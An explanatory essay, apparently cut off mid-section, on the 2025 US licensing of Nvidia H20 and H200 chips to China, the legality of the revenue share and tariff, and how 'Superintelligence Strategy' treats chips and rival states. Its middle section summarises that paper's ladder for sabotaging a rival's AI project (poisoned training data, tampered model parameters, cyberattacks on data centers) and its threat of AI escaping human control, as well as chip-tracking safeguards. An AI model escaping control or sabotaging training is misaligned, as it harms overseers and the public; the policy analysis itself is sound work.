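# US AI Chip Sales to China in 2025 and the Logic of Superintelligence Nonproliferation

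## AI chips, export controls and the three decisions of 2025

In 2025 the United States government made three decisions about which artificial intelligence (AI) chips American companies could sell to China. In April it halted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had slowed down to satisfy earlier American rules. In July it reversed itself and promised licences for the H20, which it issued in August, expecting 15 percent of the revenue in return. In December President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a far stronger chip that Nvidia had not slowed down, with a 25 percent cut for the government.

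A month before the first of these decisions, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* ("the Strategy"). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argued that states should keep AI chips out of dangerous hands, much as they guard the materials for nuclear weapons, because the chips could one day yield superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. By the end of the year, the US government had agreed to sell powerful chips to China, its main rival. Whether this was the opposite of nonproliferation, as it appears to be, depends on what the government decided, the reasons it gave, and the reasons it had given before.

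### What the chips do

A large AI model is essentially a list of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To answer a question, a computer converts it into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters, adds the products, and repeats this through many layers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while AI chips, most of which descend from video-game graphics processors, do thousands at once. The industry calls this computing power "compute".

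Training sets the values of a model's parameters. A program feeds the model text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. One chip would need centuries to train a leading model, so developers split the work among tens of thousands of chips and run them for weeks or months. The chips must exchange intermediate results throughout, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of their arithmetic.

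Running a finished model, called inference, strains the hardware differently. The model produces its answer one fragment at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again for each fragment, so the arithmetic units often sit idle while they wait for data. A chip with fast memory and slow arithmetic, such as the H20, can therefore be good for running models but a poor choice for training them. Training and inference overlap, though, because much of the work in reinforcement learning, a form of training that developers now use heavily, is inference. The model generates many trial answers, and the program reinforces the ones that succeed.

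American export rules measure how powerful a chip is mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. A chip that performs 500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 8,000. The rules also use performance relative to the chip's area, the speed of its links to other chips (interconnect bandwidth) and the speed of its memory. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that stayed under the limits on some of these properties, and regulators have then changed the limits.

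### Licences and the controls of 2022 and 2023

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular kind of good to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides on licences for AI chips. Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on the policy BIS uses to review applications. It can apply a presumption of denial, refusing unless there is a strong reason to approve, or review case by case, judging each application against stated conditions. According to a note by the law firm Covington (2026), applications to send advanced AI chips to China mostly face the presumption of denial, which for most purposes amounts to a ban.

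The requirement also covers shipments to China from third countries, and sales in most of the rest of the world to companies headquartered in China. If it applied only to shipments from the United States, it would accomplish little, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI chips.

BIS first imposed controls of this kind on AI chips in October 2022. The Biden administration feared that China's military would use the chips, as DW and many others reported. In a speech three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader aim. He said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in such technologies, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as it could. The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best chips. It applied only to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with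 other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the second condition, which extended the controls to those versions and several other chips, including a gaming card. Nvidia's China business shrank quickly. *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’* (Lim, 2024) reports the effect on the first full quarter after the change. In late 2023 Nvidia responded by announcing the H20, which had arithmetic slow enough to pass the new threshold but still had fast memory.

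In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which would have required licences for Nvidia's best chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. In May, Trump's officials announced that they would rescind the rule, loosening controls on nearly every country except China. A few weeks earlier, they had tightened the rules for China, closing the one route into the Chinese market that the Biden administration had left open.

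### April 2025: the H20 needs a licence

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to the other countries under American arms embargoes, and to companies based in any of them. BIS can impose such a requirement by notifying a single company, without publishing a rule. According to Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to July 27, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. On April 14 officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, disclosed that its China chip, the MI308, also needed a licence.

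Officials told Nvidia that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China, a narrow reason that the company disclosed in a securities filing of April 15. The 2022 rules already forbade supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, whatever the speed of the individual chip. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, cited a policy group's claim that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer rule. The group also wrote that the machine on which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model probably broke the rule. These were the group's inferences, not findings by BIS. If they were right, the H20 was being used to train large models, which its slow arithmetic should have made it bad at. A buyer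 can make up for slow chips by connecting more of them.

The new controls did not quite match the concern about supercomputers used to justify them. That concern is mainly about training, or about scientific and military simulation, but the government defined the newly controlled chips partly by memory bandwidth, which matters most for running models. This extended the controls from how fast China could train AI to how fast it could use it, and no official publicly argued for that step at the time.

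Two figures are in circulation for the cost to Nvidia. On April 15 the company forecast charges of about $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and for parts it had committed to buy. When Nvidia (2025) reported its results on May 28, it booked a charge of $4.5 billion. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, explained that the charge was lower because the company had managed to reuse some of the materials.

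In the same results, Nvidia reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect, about a tenth of its revenue, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It estimated that it would lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter. It later sold roughly $650 million of H20s to one unrestricted customer outside China, but Chinese customers bought none from May to July.

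Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, had tried to prevent the April requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China* repeats reports that he spent $1 million on a dinner with the president before the decision. The government imposed the requirement anyway, which counts against the view that Nvidia simply bought its policy from the start.

### July and August 2025: a promise, then licences

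On July 14, after Huang had met Trump in Washington, Nvidia announced on its blog that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government "has assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted". Nvidia could not ship any chips until it received the licences. The company did not mention any payment.

The reversal drew immediate objections, and by July 22 lawmakers were asking Trump to reconsider (S&P Global, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earths. China dominates the supply of these metals, which are used in magnets for motors, missiles and many other products. By Lutnick's account, the administration had treated permission to sell the chip as something to trade with Beijing. This bargain differed from the one that followed, but some critics found it no more reassuring.

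The government issued the licences in August, allowing Nvidia to ship certain H20 products to certain customers in China. It expected 15 percent of the revenue in return. The arrangement also included AMD. Trump told reporters on August 11 that he had asked for 20 percent in exchange for approval and that Huang had negotiated him down to 15.

Few H20 sales followed. On August 27 Kress told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to put the 15 percent into effect, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast, but estimated that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the quarter if "geopolitical" issues went away. It ultimately recorded about $60 million of revenue under the August licences, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report for the year to January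 2026. Fifteen percent of that is $9 million, which is negligible for a company with $215.9 billion in revenue that year and a government with a budget in the trillions, so the arrangement mattered mainly as a precedent.

By July 2025, officials had decided to let the H20 go to China and had tied that decision to trade talks. No one reported a payment until at least four weeks later, in August, when the promised licences had to be issued. Many accounts merge the two events, which makes it look as if the administration lifted the restriction in exchange for a share of the revenue. Trump's own account does make the payment a condition of the licences, but he seems to have added that condition to a reversal his administration had already promised. The two therefore call for separate criticism, the reversal for whatever it conceded to China and the condition for putting a price on the licences.

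### December 2025: the H200

The H200 and the H20 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, but the H200 is the full-strength chip that Nvidia sells outside China. The controls of 2022 and 2023 had kept chips of its class out of China from the start. In late November, Lutnick said the decision on the H200 rested with Trump, who made it on December 8.

On 8 December 2025, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had informed President Xi Jinping that the United States would let Nvidia ship H200s to "approved customers in China, and other Countries", under conditions that would protect national security, and that Xi had "responded positively" (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025). The post gave the government's share as "$25%". A White House official confirmed that this meant 25 percent, up from 15 percent in August (The Express Tribune, 2025). The Commerce Department was still working out the details of the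 arrangement, which would also apply to AMD and Intel.

The announcement excluded Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, which American customers were already buying, and Rubin, the generation due next. It gave no number of chips and named no customers. Officials presented it as a compromise between selling China everything and selling it nothing. Even so, the December proposal to license a chip that the controls were meant to stop went much further than the government's August decision, which had allowed back a chip that Nvidia built to fit under the controls. Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), from a Reuters report, called the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI processor and said the decision appeared to settle the American debate over whether to sell or withhold chips, though Beijing had told companies not to use American technology.

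The social media post had no legal force until January 13, 2026, when BIS issued a rule that moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions on supply, customers and testing. In February, BIS granted Nvidia a first licence for small amounts. Sales of licensed Hopper products reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to Financial Express (2026), and Nvidia then stopped shipping them without saying why.

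### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The August arrangement ran into two legal objections, one from a statute and one from the Constitution.

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. If the government cannot charge for considering an application, a much larger charge for granting one seems harder to justify. A defender of the 15 percent can reply that Congress meant administrative charges, not a share of later sales. That reading is hard to square with the words "in connection with", and harder still with Trump's description of the payment as what he wanted in return for approval.

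The Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court reads this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), exporters challenged a federal harbor charge of 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo, which the government defended as a fee for the upkeep of the ports. The Court unanimously held that the charge was a tax because it rose with the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbor. A charge of 15 percent of revenue also rises with value, and it is hard to name the service that Nvidia would be paying for.

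Two defences of the payment remained. The weaker one was that Nvidia had agreed to pay, which made the payment a contract rather than a tax. But Nvidia could not sell the chips without the licence, so its agreement was barely voluntary. The stronger defence was that the Constitution protects goods "exported from any State", and an H20 shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Shenzhen never enters an American state. The export rules cover that chip because Congress and BIS extended them abroad, but the ban on export taxes might not.

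On August 12 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the revenue-sharing arrangement. Nvidia warned shareholders in its July-quarter filing that any request for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement. Whoever pays an unlawful charge has the clearest right to challenge it, but Nvidia and AMD had good reason to prefer keeping 85 percent of their Chinese sales revenue to suing the official who signs their licences.

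The administration found another route for the H200. The January rule offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States. The presumption of denial still applies if the same chip goes to China from Taiwan or anywhere else. The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, or a representative sample, before export. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to come to the United States first. On January 14, a day after BIS issued the rule, Trump signed a proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports for national security. The proclamation put a 25 percent tariff on imports of chips in roughly this performance range, with relief for chips that help build up American industry. Both measures took effect on January 15. Covington concluded that the tariff would presumably apply to chips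 bound for China when they arrived for testing, and Nvidia treats this as settled in its annual report.

The 25 percent that Trump had announced as a share of sales became a customs duty, which resolves much of the legal problem. The Constitution forbids duties on exports but allows them on imports. Because an importer owes the duty at the port whether or not BIS later approves the export, it is not on its face a fee for considering an application. The duty also has a published legal basis, which the 15 percent never had.

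The case against the tariff looks weaker than the case against August's 15 percent arrangement, but it has some merit. The chips enter the country only to be exported again, because the licensing rule leaves them no other promising route to China, so the scheme as a whole collects a quarter of the value of goods bound for export. The detour also removes the better of the two defences of the August arrangement, since a chip shipped from a laboratory in Texas or California is clearly exported from a state. But courts are usually reluctant to treat an import duty as an export tax just because the goods are later exported, and the testing also serves a separate purpose, which is to check that Nvidia ships what BIS licensed.

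The change from a revenue share to a tariff has also confused later reporting. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, on the halt of November 2026, still cited Huang's promise of 15 percent of revenue. That figure dates from August 2025 and applied to the H20. Any charge on licensed H200s was a 25 percent tariff on entry.

### The charge that security was for sale

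Critics in both parties objected to the payment itself, whatever its legal form. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, warned in August against a precedent that would give the government an incentive to license technology that improves China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the administration could not treat the same export as both a national security threat and a chance to raise revenue. He argued that putting a price on it would signal to allies and adversaries that American security principles were negotiable.

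Krishnamoorthi argues that if H20s in Chinese data centers endanger Americans, taking 15 percent of the proceeds does not make Americans safer, and if the chips are harmless, Nvidia should be free to sell them without giving the government a cut. The argument is good but not conclusive. A risk can be real but small, and a government that thinks the commercial benefits nearly outweigh it might reasonably let some money tip the balance. Governments tax many harmful things without banning them. But that defence requires an estimate of the harm, and the administration published none. In April it had cited the risk of the chips being used in supercomputers to justify an indefinite licence requirement. The chip had not changed by August, and officials did not explain why that risk no longer prevented sales.

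Moolenaar's worry about incentives applies whether or not a particular sale is dangerous, because an agency that earns money from approving sales will find it a little harder to refuse them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not ease this worry when he described the August terms as a model the government could extend to other industries. The sums were small at first, but if the 25% tariff applied to the full value of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales in the autumn quarter of 2026, it raised about $600 million in those three months.

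As part of the administration's reply, Trump argued in December that the old controls had failed on their own terms. He said the Biden administration had made American companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, which slowed innovation and hurt workers (The National, 2025). The last point is a matter of judgement, but the claim that nobody wanted the products is false. Chinese customers bought $4.6 billion of H20s in part of one quarter, and Nvidia wrote off another $4.5 billion because the government had stopped sales to buyers who still wanted the chips.

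Trump also argued that the sales served both security and prosperity, because they would support American jobs and bring in money for taxpayers, while the United States would keep its lead in AI by keeping the best chips at home. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, put it more carefully. In the bureau's press release for the January rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), he said that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. This answers the charge of selling security, because it implies that security did not require the ban. On this view, security depended on the gap between the best American chips and the ones China could buy, so Washington could safely allow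 sales of the H200 once Blackwell was in American data centers and Rubin was on the way.

That is an old principle, close to the policy of staying a couple of generations ahead that Sullivan had declared insufficient in September 2022. The December decision therefore dropped a principle of the Biden years, as Trump said when he announced that the era was over. It is less clear that the decision dropped one of Trump's own principles, since the only reason his officials had given in April was about supercomputers, and they neither repeated nor withdrew it.

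The critics who spoke of principles for sale mostly meant the Biden-era principle of denying China the chips and keeping the US lead as large as possible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wrote about who should have advanced chips, but they may not have meant the same principle. Whether the decisions of 2025 abandoned theirs depends on whom they wanted to keep the chips from.

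## What the Superintelligence Strategy says about chips and rival states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, wanted to keep AI chips away from "rogue actors", by which they meant terrorist groups and small pariah states. China is in neither category. They expected to restrain China mainly through deterrence, with each superpower ready to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. But they also wrote that chips may come to define a nation's power, and they dismissed a programme that included selling chips to adversaries as "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy". Supporters and critics of the 2025 sales can therefore both quote the Strategy, and judging between them requires understanding the purpose of each part.

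### The three parts and their targets

*Superintelligence Strategy* warns about threats from rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. It proposes a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation, and competitiveness.

Superintelligence Strategy uses deterrence to influence what great powers intend to do with advanced AI. It assumes that more than one of them will have it, and aims to make each too afraid of the others to use it in a bid for dominance. Nonproliferation limits the capabilities of groups such as terrorists, who may not care about retaliation. It covers chips ("compute security"), the models and the research behind them ("information security"), and safeguards against the misuse of AI services ("AI security"). Competitiveness means gaining strength relative to other states. It covers drones, chip factories, visas for scientists, legal duties for AI agents,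 and ways to keep politics stable while AI takes over people's jobs.

In an appendix the authors suggest how a government could measure its progress on each part. These are the measures that concern states and chips:

| Part | Target | Purpose | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Superpowers | Restrain their intent | Number of unknown software flaws that would let a state disable a major AI project |
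| Nonproliferation | Rogue actors | Limit their capabilities | Number of high-end AI chips in unknown locations |
| Competitiveness | Other states | Gain relative power | Share of high-end AI chips made at home; share of GDP that comes from AI |

None of these measures counts the chips in China. If Nvidia sold 10,000 H200s to a Chinese company and American officials always knew where they were, the number of chips in unknown locations would stay the same, but it would rise by ten if a smuggler brought ten into China undetected. The appendix is short and may not have been written with this case in mind, but it is consistent with the paper's chapter on nonproliferation.

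### How mutual assured AI malfunction would work

The central idea of the Strategy is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The argument begins with AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that matches a world-class researcher and works 100 times as fast, which on paper would supply the labour of a million researchers. They also consider a much smaller overall speed-up of tenfold, which would still achieve ten years of progress in one. A state that ran this process first might reach superintelligence while its rivals were years behind.

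Rivals of a state building superintelligence would have reason to fear the project whether or not the state kept control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while a state that kept control could use the AI to invent weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. "Superintelligence Strategy" mentions technology that reveals submarines in the open ocean, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. A country that could no longer strike back would be at its rival's mercy. The paper concludes that a superpower would rather wreck such a project than wait for the outcome.

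Superintelligence Strategy arranges the rival state's options as a ladder. The first step is espionage, for instance through the phones and messaging software that AI researchers use at work. Next is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders corrupt the training data, tamper with the model's parameters or make the chips fail more often. If that is not enough, the rival can openly launch a cyberattack on the data center or the power plant that feeds it. After that it can use missiles, though the paper says they are probably unnecessary. At the top of the ladder, the rival attacks many data centers at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

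Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so the victim of a careful attack may not realise it happened. This makes covert sabotage safer for the attacker, but an attack that nobody notices can only delay a project. To deter a rival's project, a state has to make the rival believe in advance that it is able and willing to attack. Superintelligence Strategy therefore recommends that each side make its readiness known and explain which actions belong to which step of escalation, so that a rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centers far from cities and using the threat of sabotage as leverage to obtain inspections.

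Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would fail if it tried to protect its project instead. Data centers above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and make the site very hard to cool or expand. A rival could sabotage it during the extra years of construction. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it after it opened, and the rival could always threaten something else the state values.

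Superintelligence Strategy uses similar reasoning against an American attempt to reach superintelligence first. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had proposed a Manhattan Project to do this in November 2024. In the paper's diagram, such a project ends in American dominance only if China fails to sabotage it, the United States stays ahead, the researchers keep control of the AI, and the AI produces a decisive weapon. The other paths lead to escalation, American defeat or human extinction. The paper assigns no probabilities to these paths, so the diagram helps to show what could go wrong but gives little indication of how likely it is.

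*Superintelligence Strategy* and later statements by its co-author Dan Hendrycks differ on how much of this deterrent already exists. The paper's abstract says that MAIM "already describes" the situation of the AI superpowers. Hendrycks was more cautious in a podcast interview later that month (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025), saying that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China currently talked in these terms. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also treats the argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics that September, again describes what capable nations would do if a rival's project seemed to threaten their survival.

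China could sabotage an American AI project without any H200s, so the sales hardly affect its ability to deter the United States. But they do add to the Chinese computing power that the United States might one day have to threaten. If Beijing does not yet believe in that threat, the main restraint that "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes on China's use of its chips is not yet in place. The paper's authors could reply that superintelligence does not exist yet either, and that they published early so that governments would have a plan ready when they needed one.

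### Chips as enriched uranium

The goal of compute security in Superintelligence Strategy is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". The paper focuses on chips because people can copy data and algorithms, while chips are physical objects that come from a small number of factories and that officials can count. It also argues that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, so a group without chips can make little progress.

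"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes tracking each chip from sale to scrap. Before a sale, the seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any transfers the buyer plans. Buyers with a good record might earn an exemption if they report every resale and move. The paper would give this work to existing agencies such as BIS, which it says could start quickly without holding up legitimate trade.

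The Superintelligence Strategy proposes that officers visit data centers after a sale and check the chips against the declared inventory. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras like those used by nuclear inspectors would show whether the chips are still there. Analysts would search satellite images for undeclared data centers. When an owner says that a chip is broken or obsolete, someone would have to verify its disposal, or the owner could secretly resell it. Anyone caught with unauthorised chips would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future shipments.

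Superintelligence Strategy also proposes security features on the chips themselves, partly through updates to firmware, the software closest to the hardware. A chip can estimate its location by exchanging signals with several computers in known places, because the delay limits how far away each one can be. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in. A chip outside its permitted area could shut itself down. Another feature would require chips to obtain a new cryptographic approval at regular intervals, so a stolen chip would eventually stop working. Others would let a chip connect only to approved chips, or would block it from training models unless the owner had permission. Superintelligence Strategy treats the firmware as an imperfect supplement to export controls, intended to reduce the number of working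 chips that reach smugglers.

The comparison with uranium fits tracking chips better than it fits banning their sale to China. Countries sell each other enriched uranium for power stations under agreements about its use, and inspectors check that nobody diverts it. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. Superintelligence Strategy cites that treaty as an example of powers uniting to keep dangerous material from terrorists, and China is one of those powers.

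But the comparison with uranium also has a flaw that supports critics of the sales. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 percent or less, and a bomb normally needs around 90 percent, so inspectors can measure whether a shipment suits a reactor or a weapon. AI chips have no such grades, and the same H200 can run a shopping assistant or help train a military model. In this respect a powerful chip is more like bomb-grade uranium, because the buyer can switch to the dangerous use without further processing. The proposed block on unapproved training would create something like a civilian grade of chip, but *Superintelligence Strategy* offers it as one possible feature among several and does not make exports depend on it.

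### Reasons to think the authors would refuse China the chips

Superintelligence Strategy rejects several strategies, including the "hands-off" approach, whose supporters want no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. They would sell chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries, and let anyone download the most advanced American models. In an American national security paper from 2025, "adversaries" plainly includes China. The US government did not adopt this approach. It required licences, limited the H200 to approved customers and held back Blackwell. One can oppose selling to anyone with money and still accept some sales to Chinese firms, but the paper's wording strongly suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues do not think selling chips to an adversary is harmless.

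The smuggling example in *Superintelligence Strategy* also involves China. A facility in Singapore obtains chips under a valid licence and then illegally reroutes them there. The example probably uses China because American law already barred such chips from going there; it would be a strange choice if the only concern were terrorists and pariah states. The paper calls for existing export controls to be more robust and thorough, and nowhere suggests loosening them. However, the smuggling in this example is detected because the chips are not at their recorded location. If Washington had licensed the same chips for a Chinese buyer, their location would match the records and inspectors would have nothing to report.

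The Superintelligence Strategy predicts that AI agents will do much of the work people do now, so a country's economic strength will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it on. Countries with more chips could outcompete the others. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that the United States and China had similar models and data, that China had something of an edge in energy, and that America's main advantage was in chips. The United States would need a good reason to sell its main advantage to its main competitor, and the Strategy doesn't give one.

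Superintelligence Strategy also warns that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt the West's AI industry much more than China's, and could even give China a decisive lead, because the West depends on Taiwanese factories for its best chips. It notes that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within ten years in double digits. Meanwhile, China spends about as much on its own chip industry every year as the United States committed in total under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American factories. The paper recommends building factories at home but does not discuss what the danger implies for exports. If new supplies stopped, each country would have to rely largely on the chips it already had, and China would still have any H200s it had bought before the invasion.

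The expert version of the Strategy, dated April 14, 2025, also contains traces of an argument for restriction that it never makes. The subsection on chip manufacturing ends by introducing "a restrictive rather than constructive AI chip strategy", but the next subsection is about immigration. A diagram for the same chapter lists export controls alongside domestic manufacturing as a way to guarantee access to chips. Controls meant to make a country more competitive would presumably apply to its competitors, and the Strategy discusses China more than any other competitor. These traces may be left over from an earlier draft or the result of an editing mistake, so they deserve little weight, but they do suggest that the authors had thought about export controls for purposes other than stopping terrorists.

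### Reasons to think they had other buyers in mind

*Superintelligence Strategy*, however, defines the rogue actors it would keep chips from as terrorist groups and small pariah states, and its nonproliferation chapter repeatedly mentions terrorists. The Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, listed the targets as terrorist groups and non-state actors in a short newsletter summary of the paper. When Hendrycks said of AI chips "don't sell it to them" in the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he meant rogue actors. He added that the United States and China could cooperate on this, because neither gains if such groups acquire the means to make biological weapons.

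Hendrycks addressed the question more directly when he released the paper. He distinguished denying computing power to terrorists from stopping powerful states from acquiring or using it. He wrote that the latter was worth considering, but that it was a different policy from the one he was proposing, which focused on rogue states and non-state groups. His reason was that powerful nations can deter each other in various ways, while nobody can reliably deter a terrorist group.

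*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects an American monopoly on AI models that someone could turn into weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider whether everyone, one dominant state, or a number of "responsible states" should have such models, and they recommend the last. They never say outright that China counts as responsible, but they contrast responsible states with rogue ones, and their theory of deterrence assumes that China is rational enough to deter. They also write that superpowers should compete in areas such as chip production and drones instead of each trying to be the only state with capable AI. This is not an argument for selling chips to China, since a country can refuse to supply a rival without seeking a monopoly.

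Superintelligence Strategy also treats Chinese theft of AI models as a risk the US can live with. It recommends that AI companies protect their models against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but argues that protecting them against the most capable states would take years and would mean driving out the many Chinese researchers on whom American companies rely. It adds that publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a superpower stealing it. Tolerating theft of the models is consistent with opposing chip sales to China. A stolen model is useless without chips to run it on, so the harder it is to protect the models, the more it matters who has the chips.

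"Superintelligence Strategy" treats China as a partner in nonproliferation, most plainly when it compares China with Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons there through the Nunn–Lugar programme, to keep them from reaching anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues want Washington to urge China to safeguard its AI chips for the same reason, and they think China may do so if the United States first starts treating its own chips like fissile material. The proposal assumes that China will have chips worth guarding, but it does not imply that the United States should supply them, just as Nunn–Lugar helped Russia secure the uranium it had without sending it more.

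### What the authors have said since

Neither Hendrycks nor Schmidt appears to have commented publicly on the H20 or H200 sales under his own name. It is unclear what Wang, who was Meta's chief AI officer by August 2025, thinks of the sales.

The closest thing to a comment from Hendrycks is *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, an unsigned item in the newsletter of his organisation, the Center for AI Safety. It appeared soon after the August deal over the H20 and suggested that renting chips to China might be better than selling them. Under this arrangement, called remote access, the chips sit in a data center under American control and Chinese customers use them over the internet. The supplier always knows where the chips are and can cut a customer off.

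This is close to the reasoning behind compute security. Someone whose main aim was to deny China computing power would also object to renting it out, because a rented chip can train a model as well as a purchased one. The newsletter put more emphasis on keeping control of the hardware. But it also favoured renting for the leverage it would give Washington, and its example of an unauthorised user was the Chinese military, which is not a rogue actor in the Strategy's sense. So people close to Hendrycks were worried about more than terrorists getting access to the chips.

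When Trump approved H200 sales to China in December, the Center for AI Safety's *Trump’s preemption executive order* reported the terms of the deal and the critics' objections without taking a side. That month a guest writer attacked the decision in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). Hendrycks is the magazine's editor-in-chief and his center funds it, according to his author page, AI Frontiers' *Dan Hendrycks*. Publishing the article shows that he thought the argument worth printing, but not that he agreed with it.

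### The standard for a licensed sale

Superintelligence Strategy never discusses a licensed sale to a known Chinese company, so the standard for one has to be inferred from what it says about chips in general. On nonproliferation grounds, the sale would be acceptable if the American government knew which chips were going to which company, was told about every later move or resale, and could check these reports until the chips were scrapped. It would be unacceptable if the government lost track of the chips after they arrived, even if the buyer was respectable, because the buyer could then pass them to someone who wasn't. The government's share of the revenue, whether 15 percent, 25 percent or nothing, doesn't affect this test.

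The test is hard to pass in China. Location checks accurate to tens or hundreds of kilometres can reveal that a chip has left Singapore for China, but not that a chip sold legally to an internet company in Beijing has moved to a military laboratory across the city. Once chips are in China lawfully, the US government would have to rely mostly on inspectors and cameras, and it would need China's permission to use either. Superintelligence Strategy expresses hope that China would cooperate out of self-interest. China has an interest in keeping chips from terrorists, but it has no similar interest in showing Americans which of its own institutions are using them.

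Passing this test would also settle only the nonproliferation question. Superintelligence Strategy's account of competitiveness implies that even a fully tracked chip in a reputable Chinese data center strengthens America's main rival, which counts against the sale. The paper does not specify how much this should count. It sets no limit on how powerful a chip may be or how many China may have, and it does not weigh China's added strength against America's gains from the trade. Its main remedy for a superpower that might use its chips to pursue superintelligence is the threat of sabotage.

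The Strategy therefore permits licensed chip sales to China in principle, under strict conditions, but also gives national strength as a reason to refuse them. Justifying an outright ban would further require arguing that the United States should hold back China's AI even when it knows exactly where every chip is.

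## The case for denying China advanced chips

Compute denial means withholding advanced chips from a rival state so that its AI stays behind. Its supporters would do this even if American inspectors could locate every chip in China. They include Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser when BIS imposed the controls of 2022, members of Congress from both parties, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

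1. A country's computing power largely determines how capable its AI is and how widely it can use it.
2. China will not be able to make enough good chips of its own for some years.
3. If superintelligence is near, a lead of a few years or less could decide which country dominates.
4. Every advanced chip that the United States sells to China therefore shortens a lead on which American security may depend.

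### From chips to a lead

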